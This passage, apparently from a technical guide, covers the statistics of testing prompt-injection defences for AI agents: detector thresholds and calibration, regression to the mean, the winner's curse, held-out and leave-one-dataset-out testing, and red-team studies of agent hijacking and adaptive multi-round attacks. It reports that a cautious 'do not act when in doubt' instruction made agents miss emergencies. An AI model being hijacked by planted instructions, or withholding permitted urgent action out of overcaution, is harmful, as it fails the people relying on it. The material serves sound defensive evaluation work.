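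The rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that 10% of the inputs given a probability of 10% really are attacks. A detector's raw score usually isn't calibrated. Even a detector that is well calibrated on test data can be wrong in real use if attacks are rarer there. If half the test inputs are attacks, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an input is an attack. If only 1 input in 1,000 is an attack in real use, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. With *M* at 100 times *F*, the filter should let that input through.

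Detectors can also be confidently wrong. In tests by Lan and colleagues, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave the attacks it missed an average probability of 1.1% of being attacks. Calibrating the scores with labelled examples raised this average to 29% but didn't change the order of the scores, so the detector couldn't catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. Calibration can also fail when attacks change.

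A developer without calibrated probabilities can instead choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of errors on labelled examples, adjusted for the real attack rate. In this made-up example, a false alarm has a weight of 1 and 1 input in 1,000 is an attack.

| Filter setting | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Cost per 1,000 inputs if *M* = 100 | Cost per 1,000 inputs if *M* = 5 |
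|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 | 5 |
| High threshold | 80% | 0.1% | 21 | 2 |
| Low threshold | 95% | 1% | 15 | 10 |

The low threshold is best when a missed attack costs 100, but it is worse than no filter when a missed attack costs 5.

### One threshold or two

With two thresholds, a filter can block inputs with high scores, allow those with low scores and send the rest for review. Lan and colleagues use illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. If reviews were always right, review would have the lowest expected penalty for inputs with a probability of attack between 0.5% and 50%.

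Real reviewers make mistakes. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and set its threshold to miss as few attacks as possible. On the data used to set the threshold, the reviewer missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs. In the main test, missing no more than 1% of attacks overall required each of the three detectors to send more than 91% of inputs for review, and the system then blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

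*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared designs with one and two thresholds. Jev scored how harmful each request to a small Qwen chat model was. In the two-threshold design, it blocked requests that scored 0.90 or higher and allowed those below 0.30. For scores in between, the chat model wrote a reply and Jev checked it before the user saw it. The harmful requests came from the AdvBench and XSTest collections. XSTest also has safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

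| Design | AdvBench requests answered (of 520) | Harmful XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (of 250) | Replies reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 349 | 178 | 3 | 0 |
| One threshold, 0.50 | 2 | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| One threshold, 0.765 | 4 | 29 | 10 | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 0.30 and 0.90 | 3 | 37 | 10 | 79 |

The two-threshold design refused fewer safe prompts than the single threshold of 0.50. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 did the same and let fewer harmful requests through than the two-threshold design. Of the 13 replies that the second check blocked, 6 were answers to safe prompts. Retuning both designs gave the two-threshold design a small advantage on the prompts used for tuning, but not on a separate set.

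These are single prompts from users, not agent tasks, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would fail because of Jev's false alarms or how well Jev would detect instructions planted in email.

### Count the harm to the whole task

Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026), in *SentryBench*, use a single harm score for agents that handle emergency calls and public alerts. Such an agent can fail to send help or can act without good reason, for example by broadcasting a false alert. The score is

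harm = average of (cost of a missed emergency × missed) + (cost of an unwarranted action × acted)

Here "missed" and "acted" are 1 if the error happened and 0 if it didn't. The costs vary from case to case.

Telling three models not to act when in doubt raised the harm score for all of them, from 0.85 to 1.33 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.00 to 1.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.00 to 1.60 for GPT-5. The instruction cut the attack success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points, while Sonnet and GPT-5 acted on none of the urgent cases in the control group. Another defence, which passed important actions to a human only when it found suspicious text, lowered the score for Haiku and GPT-5 and left Sonnet's unchanged. The score doesn't count the human's time, so it may make this defence look better than it is.

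A single score makes defences easy to compare, but the ranking can depend on how much weight each type of error is given. Yusuf and colleagues leave testing other weight ratios to future work. Until that is done, readers also need the separate error rates.

The provider's own filter stopped 11 to 15 prompts in each condition before they reached GPT-5, so Yusuf and colleagues report separate results for the model and the whole system. Without an added defence, GPT-5 failed to act on 62.5% of the urgent control cases it received, while the whole system failed on 66.7%. These figures match 5 of 8 cases and 6 of 9, so the filter probably blocked one real emergency. GPT-5's attack success rate of zero is weak evidence because it rests on as few as 12 cases that got past the filter. With 12 cases, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

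### Measure false alarms on the agent's own work

A false positive rate measured on one kind of text may greatly underestimate the rate on another. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench results.

Filters that check an agent's replies can have the same problem. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) used Llama-Guard-3-8B to check eight models' replies to harmful requests. The filter's false positive rate was 7–9% when the models answered without looking anything up, 14–18% when the prompt included a web page, and 21–25% when an agent fetched the page with a tool. A developer who tuned this filter on a chatbot could get about three times as many false alarms after giving the chatbot a tool to fetch web pages.

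The filter was still useful, since it cut the agents' rate of harmful replies from 46.4% to 5.1%. But every request in the test was harmful, so the filter's false alarms were all harmless replies to harmful requests. Its false alarm rate on ordinary tasks could be very different.

### Choose the threshold

The developer should first decide what share of clean tasks they are willing to lose, for example 2%. They can then run the filter on the tool results from a set of clean tasks and record the highest score in each task. A threshold flags every task whose highest score reaches it, so the developer can count how many tasks each threshold would flag. This count also accounts for clustered errors, so the developer doesn't need to assume that errors are independent.

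A threshold that flags exactly 20 of 1,000 tasks meets the 2% budget only on average, and the true rate could easily be higher. A threshold that flags at most 12 gives about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, if the tasks are independent and resemble future ones. Here is a made-up result for the inbox assistant.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Hard benign tasks flagged | Attacks caught |
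|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.1% | 24% | 93% |
| 0.80 | 3.0% | 11% | 85% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% | 5% | 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 2% | 40% |

The developer would choose a threshold of 0.93. If catching 71% of attacks isn't enough, they need a better filter or tighter limits on the agent's actions, because lowering the threshold would exceed the budget.

The next step is to check the chosen threshold on separate tasks and attacks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds that refused at most 10% of safe prompts, but those thresholds refused 14% of held-out safe prompts. Chance could explain the difference, since the held-out set had only 100 safe prompts, but a developer with a firm limit on how many safe prompts the filter refuses needs to know about it before release.

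The developer also needs to run the agent with the filter on, because a flagged result doesn't always make the agent fail its task and an attack that gets through doesn't always succeed. The final report should include benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate at the chosen threshold, along with the full table of thresholds. Readers who face a different attack rate, or who weigh false alarms against missed attacks differently, can then choose another threshold.

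Retraining the filter means choosing the threshold again, even if the training data stays the same. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

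## Check that a fix caused the improvement

Suppose an update breaks some tasks, so the developer adds a filter and reruns those tasks. Many of them now pass. This can happen even if the filter does nothing, because the developer picked tasks that had just failed.

Suppose two identical versions of the inbox assistant each have an 80% chance of passing each of 200 attacked tasks. After one run of each version, about 200 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 tasks will look like negative flips, although nothing has got worse. If the developer reruns the unchanged new version on those 32 tasks, about 32 × 0.8 = 26 will pass, so a fix that does nothing would seem to repair about 80% of the regressions.

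This effect is called regression to the mean. Results chosen for being unusually bad or unusually good tend to be closer to average the next time. The new version passes about 160 of the 200 tasks in its first run. In a second run, it will fail about 32 of those and pass about 32 of the 40 it failed before, so the total stays about the same. A developer who reruns only the 40 failures will see the 32 new passes but miss the 32 new failures.

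In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) retried 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks, giving each method up to three new attempts per failure. Starting again with no help repaired 6.90% of the failures, asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29%, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%. Without the plain reruns for comparison, the critic might have got credit for 20 repairs. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once, even at temperature zero.

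### Compare the fix with doing nothing

The simplest control is to rerun the unfixed version on the same tasks, as many times as the fixed one. In the example above, a fix would have to repair clearly more than 26 of the 32 tasks to show any benefit. If the fix lets the agent try three times, the unfixed version should also get three tries.

*Sentry* (2026) used this kind of control to test a system that steps in when an agent seems to be failing. At 200 such points, the experiment ran the agent twice from the same state, once with the system's help and once without. The agent got past the problem 60.5% of the time with help and 33.5% without. The help clearly worked, but more than half of the recoveries with help would probably have happened anyway. An agent that gets past one problem may still fail the task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed 164 scholarly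 works and found that improvements in one part of a system often fail to improve the final result.

The developer should also confirm each regression before trying to fix it. If they keep only the tasks that the new version fails in all of three more runs, then of the 32 false regressions, an average of 32 × 0.2³ = 0.26 will remain. A task that the update broke, and that the new version now passes only 10% of the time, has a 73% chance of staying on the list. The developer should rerun the old version too, because its original pass may have been luck. They should exclude all these runs when measuring the fix, because the runs determined which tasks to include.

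The fix then has to be tested on every task, including those that passed before. An instruction to ignore anything phrased as an order might repair ten attacked tasks but break fifteen hard benign ones. Luan and colleagues' own method restarts a run from a suspicious step with advice on what went wrong. It repaired 20.15% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 3.73% for restarting from a random step without that advice. But they tested it only on failed runs, so the results don't show how often it would disrupt a successful one.

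Retesting an unchanged agent can also show how much a score varies without any update. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem each time. On the second run, it failed nine problems it had solved the first time and solved six it had failed. They also gave the model another 128 attempts at each of 25 harder problems that it had failed 128 times in a row. It solved seven of them once each.

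Requiring two correct answers before counting a problem as gained removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared eleven evaluations of the untrained model with each other, 5.8% of such problems still met the stricter rule. A control with no false gains in one run may therefore have some in the next. The controls also confirmed that some losses were real. Training models on their own answers made them lose 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, while an unchanged model appeared to lose about eight.

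### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several fixes creates a similar bias. Suppose the developer tries ten filters that are equally good, so the assistant's true pass rate is 70% with each one. If each filter gets its own 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

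70 + 1.54 × 4.6 = 77%

The winning filter's score is 7 points too high and will probably fall when the developer tests the filter again. This effect is called the winner's curse, and the SAGE study acknowledged it in its own improvement loop.

Testing all ten filters on the same 100 tasks reduces the bias. If those tasks happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, so only the errors specific to each filter affect which one wins. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the standard deviation of each filter's own error is half that of its total error, and the winner will score about 73.5% on average.

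The bias also shrinks if the filters really differ in quality. From a formula in Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*,

average overstatement = *k* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

Here *e* is the standard deviation of each candidate's own error, *s* is the standard deviation of their true quality, and *k* depends on the number of candidates (1.54 for ten). If the filters are equally good, *s* is zero and the overstatement is *k* × *e*, or 7 points when each filter has its own tasks. If *s* equals *e*, the overstatement falls to 5 points. Small differences between defences are therefore especially suspect. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, reports that when simple defences had small effects, their confidence intervals often overlapped substantially with those for no defence.

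Repeatedly selecting edits by their scores can produce a large false gain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a loop tests 99 edits that have no effect and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop accepts about four edits and reports an average gain of 2.5 standard errors. With 100 tasks per edit and a true pass rate of 70%, that is about 11.5 percentage points.

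Hu and Tang measured the bias in real loops, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds. Each loop reused the same questions to choose among the rewrites, and the final instructions were then tested on 600 other questions. With 16 reused questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600 others. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The prompt optimizer GEPA had the same problem. When it used 16 customer banking queries to choose prompts, its score on those queries rose by 18.8 points, but its score on separate queries rose by only 1.2.

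The developer can avoid this bias by choosing the filter on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. In the example, the winner would then score 70% on average, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to the new tasks. The developer should also run the agent without a filter on the test set, so that the measured gain is free of this bias too. If the winner does badly and the developer tries the runner-up on the same test set, the developer is now using that set to choose a filter and needs a new one to measure the final choice.

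Scores from a separate test set are still noisy. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, scoring the original and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Many real gains are smaller than 5.7 points, so 64 questions are too few to confirm them.

A developer with few tasks can split the test pool many times instead of once. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a fixed shortlist of candidates and tasks not used to create it. For each split, the developer uses one part of the pool to set how much weight each candidate gets and the other part to measure the weighted result. The average over all splits estimates how well this way of choosing works, rather than how good one particular winner is.

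Many studies don't use these controls. Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their AI systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% reported tests on tasks not used for selection, 22% measured the results of two or more complete reruns, and 19% included a control such as random feedback. The 60% figure may be too high, because a language model did most of the initial classification, and the figure was 45% in a random sample that people checked.

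### Test the filter on both versions

Even if a filter helped the old version, it may not help the new one. The developer can check by testing both versions on the same tasks, with and without the filter (a two-by-two design). Here is a made-up result for the inbox assistant.

| | Without filter | With filter | Effect of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 78% | +8 points |
| New version | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
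| Effect of update | −10 points | −16 points | |

A developer who assumed the filter would still add 8 points would expect the new version to score 68% with it, but it scores 62%. The 6-point difference between the filter's effects on the two versions is an interaction. It might occur because the new version gives up more often after a block notice. The developer needs to measure the filter's effect again after the update, because a 2-point gain may not justify the filter's cost and false alarms.

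Interactions are harder to detect than ordinary effects because they compare two differences that each contain noise. Suppose the paired results have the same variance as in the earlier model comparison, 0.165, and the filter's effects on the two versions vary independently. The developer then needs about 200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect, but about 720 for the 6-point interaction. If they only need to decide whether the new version should use the filter, they can leave out the old version, but they need about 3,200 tasks for the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain.

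Defences can also interact. The minimizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* stopped most successful attacks by itself but added no measured security once the sanitizer was in place.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as planning and tool use, on ordinary tasks. Adding up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, but some components that were harmful alone helped in certain combinations. On one benchmark, every addition to the best combination for an 8-billion-parameter model lowered the score, but with a 70-billion-parameter model, adding components raised it.

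A model that is stronger by itself can also perform worse in a particular role. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) ranked 81 pairings of models on a question-answering benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model by itself, but all nine pairings that used it as the planner placed 71st or lower.

Tests of defences often cover only one model. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, tested its defence only on an agent that used GPT-5.3-Codex. The paper acknowledges that testing one model can't show how much of the result depends on that model, and that it has no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

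### Keep everything else the same

If the developer changes the model, rewords the instructions and adds a filter all at once, they can't tell from a single before-and-after test which change helped. Ideally, they make one change at a time. If the changes have to go out together, the developer can test the full package, then retest it with each change removed in turn. This takes fewer tests than trying every combination, but it can miss overlapping safeguards, as the deletions in *Masked Erosion* showed.

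Results can also differ because of when the tests were run. *The Envelope Layer* (2026), a study of agent defences, acknowledges that it ran its four conditions group by group, so something that changed between groups could have affected the results. The programs it compared also differed in their prompts, memory and security checks, so it can't attribute differences in their results to any one feature.

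The model itself can change during a test. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) points out that one model name can refer to different internal versions, and its experiments showed that the version affects resistance to jailbreaks. Of the 72 papers on language models and security that it reviewed, more than a fifth did not clearly identify the model they used. It recommends recording the exact version or, for an online service, the date of access.

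Suppose the developer tests the assistant without the filter on Monday and with it on Tuesday. If the provider improves the model overnight, the gain will look like an effect of the filter. Running both conditions close together on each task, in random order, prevents this because a provider update halfway through will affect both about equally. But if the filter adds 8 points with the old model and 2 with the new one, the test will show a gain of about 5, which is wrong for both models. Running a few tasks on an unchanged agent throughout the test can help reveal such a shift.

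Narisetty and colleagues avoided silent updates in their test of Progent by running an open model on their own hardware. They also used scripts to keep the tasks and settings the same, and averaged three runs. Their results varied little between runs, which they took to confirm that the experiment was reproducible. But Wang points out that in such tests, variation between runs doesn't measure how much the result would change with different tasks.

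### Decide on the analysis first

Analysing the results in several ways and reporting only the most favourable one creates another winner's curse. Each extra analysis adds a chance of a false alarm, just as testing each extra slice does.

Writing the plan before the first run protects against this. For the inbox assistant, the developer could choose utility under attack as the main score and commit to rejecting the filter unless the test shows that it lowers benign utility by less than 2 points. The plan should also list the tasks, the number of runs, how errors will be handled and the rule for stopping. The developer can still explore the results afterwards, but should report anything outside the plan separately.

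Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting the 336-run main experiment. In earlier tests, loops that used only 16 questions had seemed to make the model worse at classifying banking queries. In eight new runs, the average drop was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the earlier result may have been chance. Stricter rules for accepting edits also did no better than keeping any edit that raised the score. This is evidence against expecting SAGE's gains in every loop, although Hu and Tang's rules and tasks differed from SAGE's.

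The researchers didn't follow their plan perfectly, but they listed the changes. They archived the analysis program ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of them had already finished. In a later experiment, they added four runs per condition after seeing the first results and labelled the combined analysis exploratory. A developer who finds an unexpected gain, such as the filter working especially well on calendar invitations, should likewise treat it as a hypothesis and test it on new tasks.

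## Test the fix on new attacks and new kinds of task

A fix can pass every check in the previous section and still fail on cases its developer didn't collect. These cases can be new in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What is new | Example for the inbox assistant | What to hold out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A stranger's note makes the same request in other words | Every rewording of some attacks |
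| Attack method | The planted text tries to influence the assistant in a way no earlier attack did | Every attack that uses certain methods |
| Task domain | The assistant starts to read contracts or code | Every task from some domains, including the clean and hard benign ones |
| The attacker's response | Someone sees what the filter blocks and tries again | No fixed split can test this, so someone has to attack the finished version |

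A random split doesn't properly test any of these. If the developer has ten rewordings of each attack and puts a random fifth of the texts in the test set, almost every test attack will have another rewording in the development set. The chance that it has none there is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million.

Shire and Kim avoid this in PIDS-Bench by keeping all rewordings of a text on the same side of the split, but this tests only new wording. They trained two detectors, based on the small language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and each caught about 99% of 405 disguised attacks. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so this result is little evidence that the detectors would catch new kinds.

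### Leave out a whole dataset

A detector may also perform well because the test texts come from the same collections as the training texts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. With 17 datasets, the developer trains the detector 17 times, each time on 16 of them, and tests it on the one left out. Ordinary cross-validation splits the texts at random, so the detector trains on examples from every dataset it is tested on.

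In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared the two methods on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts. For the leave-one-out test, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar, much larger one. Each detector was a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activations. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC).

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
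|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports a gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points between the ordinary test and unseen datasets, although the printed scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. With Llama, a random harmless text outranks a random attack 0.4% of the time in the ordinary test and 8.8% of the time on unseen datasets.

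One likely reason is that a detector can learn which dataset a text came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a detector that recognizes the style of one company's old emails can label them harmless without checking for an attack. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source of each text, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

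This may not explain the whole gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a fuller mix of attacks and harmless text. Fomin identified 14 features as dependent on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim they caused the gap. The leave-one-out AUC also combines scores from 17 separately trained detectors. If some of them give generally higher scores than others, the combined AUC will fall even if each one ranks its own texts well.

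The results for single datasets don't have that problem, and they vary widely. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when Fomin left it out of training, while on another it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The detector based on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks from InjecAgent, and the one based on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A developer should therefore report the result for each omitted dataset, because the average is a poor predictor of the result on a new one.

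Fomin tried seven remedies. One penalized the detector during training for keeping information that identified the dataset, and another removed that information directly. Four gave some examples more weight than others, and the last switched off the suspicious features. The remedies changed the overall leave-one-out result by between -1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better-tuned versions might help more.

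Removing the information that identified the dataset did the most harm. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Some of the features that identify a dataset apparently also help the detector identify attacks.

Leaving a whole category of attack out of training is a harder test. When Fomin removed both datasets of openly harmful requests, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Removing the datasets of injections planted in documents and tool results barely changed accuracy on those, from 62.3% to 61.6%. Training on other collections of planted injections had therefore hardly helped the detector recognize a new one. A developer who hopes to fix a filter by adding another public dataset should first test whether doing so helps it recognize new attacks.

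### Separate missed attacks from false alarms

A filter can miss attacks in new text or block harmless text, and a combined score can hide which error it makes. Shire and Kim tested detectors on 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each of four domains. The table compares DistilBERT with a simpler detector based on word frequencies.

| Domain | DistilBERT: attacks missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Word frequencies: attacks missed | Word frequencies: false alarms |
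|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

On average, DistilBERT missed 14% of attacks and flagged 7% of harmless texts, but these averages don't describe its performance in any of the four domains. If the inbox assistant used it, a lawyer might lose a quarter of their harmless messages, while a programmer would receive most of the attacks sent to them. The false alarm rate for legal texts is uncertain because it varied widely across five training runs.

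A text's layout can also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim changed each of 333 harmless prompts in three ways: they wrapped it in the JSON format that tools often use, surrounded it with other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front of it. The three detectors they had trained flagged 78% to 81% of the changed prompts. The prompts came from the hard benign set, and the detectors already flagged 38% to 47% of that set in its original form, so the new layouts seem to have roughly doubled the false alarm rate.

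Shire and Kim then tried a common fix for false alarms by adding 419 hard benign inputs to the detectors' training data. They tested the detectors on two groups of prompts that weren't in that data, one they had written themselves and one from public collections.

| Detector | False alarms on their own prompts, before → after | False alarms on public prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
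| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

A developer who tested the fix only on the first group would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. On the public prompts, it had no measurable effect on DeBERTa, and the improvement for DistilBERT could be due to differences between training runs (p = 0.13). Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Adding examples from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim didn't try it.

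The hard benign tasks in a test set need to come from several sources, with at least one source held out. If the developer writes all of them, the filter may learn the developer's style.

### Check whether the old threshold still works

A threshold chosen on one kind of text can give very different error rates on another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this with three published detectors. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to other kinds of text.

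In the table, direct attacks are prompts from the dataset Biswas used to choose the threshold. Planted overrides are instructions inside a document that change the form of the agent's answer, for example by making it reply in another language. The last column gives the misses after Biswas chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless documents.

| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Planted overrides missed | Harmless documents flagged | Planted overrides missed with new threshold |
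|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 53.2% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 83.7% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 100% |

The old threshold was supposed to flag 1% of harmless inputs but flagged up to 40% of harmless documents. Correcting the threshold made the detectors miss nearly every attack. Their scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped so much that no threshold could have worked. ProtectAI's AUC was 0.42, so harmless documents scored higher than attacks more often than not.

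A fourth detector failed for a different reason. Biswas asked a small Qwen language model whether each text contained an injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score. With its old threshold, the detector missed 80.5% of the planted overrides, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents and its AUC was 0.91. A lower threshold might fix this, but the developer would have to measure how many attacks the detector then catches, because a detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a low false positive rate.

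The planted overrides are milder than an order to forward someone's mail, and Biswas warns that data-stealing attacks may behave differently. The same detectors did much better on jailbreaks, missing between 1% and 14% of them.

Biswas also found that, on every kind of text, the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless. This was partly to be expected, because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028 and an attack had to score below them to get through. But the average scores of the missed attacks were even lower, between about 0.001 and 0.007. A filter with two thresholds, which sends uncertain inputs for review, would probably let most of these attacks through without a review.

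The usual measure of calibration can hide the problem because it compares a detector's probabilities with how often inputs are attacks, averaged over attacks and harmless inputs together. On 60 documents with planted scams or misinformation and 778 harmless ones, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) had a calibration error of only 6.2%. A detector that gave every document a score of zero would have had an error of 60 / 838, or 7.2%.

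Biswas therefore calculates the error on attacks alone, which was 90.7%. This figure measures how low the detector scores attacks. It is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the detector is badly calibrated. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a 7.2% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated on this set and have an error of 92.8% on attacks. A developer who applies the cost rule for thresholds needs to check both calibration and the share of new attacks caught.

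### How CAISI tested an upgraded Claude

Results on old attacks can also mislead readers about a new model, as they did with Gemma 3. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the upgraded model resisted previously tested attacks significantly better than the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

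CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's workspace application and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three applications.

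The held-out tasks matter because an attack could otherwise succeed by exploiting a detail of the tasks used to develop it. The 81% figure is still a little too high if CAISI picked the strongest new attack by its score on the held-out tasks, but that bias can't explain a difference of 70 points.

The test shows that the old attacks greatly understated how vulnerable the upgraded model was. It doesn't show whether the upgrade made the agent more or less safe overall, because CAISI doesn't report an equally thorough search for attacks on the earlier Sonnet, which might have been just as vulnerable.

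CAISI also looked at five attacker goals separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Success rates differed widely between goals, averaging 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

The model is now two years old, and its rates are not evidence of how current agents behave. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from about a year later, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

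That result is weaker than it sounds, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that resisted 4,999 of every 5,000 would still have a 98% chance of failing at least once. People found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and that difference is more useful to a developer choosing between them.

CAISI also found that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around, so attacks collected from an old version are a poor test of a more robust new one.

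### Attackers who learn from each attempt

Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recently published defences. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by adapting. In its benchmark, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the response to each attempt and has up to 15 rounds to succeed. The defending model starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones, like an assistant that opens each email in a new session.

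| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These rates come from 315 contests per model. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. A developer who tested only the first round would have found almost no attacks and no clear difference between the models.

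More attempts alone could explain part of the increase. To check this, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts in three scenarios, with or without access to their earlier attempts. Attackers with access succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those without it succeeded in none. Repeating a fixed attack 15 times is therefore a poor substitute for testing against an attacker who learns.

In another test on three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defender forgot each attempt and 31.5% when it remembered them. An update that changes how much an agent remembers could change its security even if the model stays the same, so the old and new versions should each be tested with the memory they will have in use.

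The same study tested a simple fix, a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later text that contradicts it. Over six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that involved false claims of authority, successful attacks fell to zero, from 13 out of 45 in one and 10 out of 45 in the other. In another scenario, where the attacker tried to extract a secret, the number stayed at 18 out of 45. The inbox assistant would also need a test with genuine corrections, such as a colleague's message that a meeting has moved, because the paragraph could make it ignore them.

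Jain and colleagues also saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each one three times against each model. The sequences worked again 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, though the replay used a more conservative definition of success, which may explain some of the failures. If a third of old attacks fail after a fix, the cause may therefore be regression to the mean rather than the fix. Developers should replay the attacks on the unfixed agent as well.

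The saved attacks worked only 11.8% of the time against the other models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, but attacks that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. This fits the one-way pattern CAISI found.

The benchmark has no working tools and checks only what the defending model writes, so its rates may not carry over to an agent that can send email.

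### Give both versions the same attack effort

An attack success rate depends on how hard the attackers try. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against the old inbox assistant and 3% against the new one, and each attempt is independent. The new version is worse, but it can look safer in a test that gives attackers 50 attempts at the old version and only 10 at the new one.

| Version | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts |
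|---|---|---|
| Old (2% per attempt) | 18% | 64% |
| New (3% per attempt) | 26% | 78% |

The unequal test would show a fall from 64% to 26%. This can easily happen because people have usually had months to attack the old version by the time the new one is ready.

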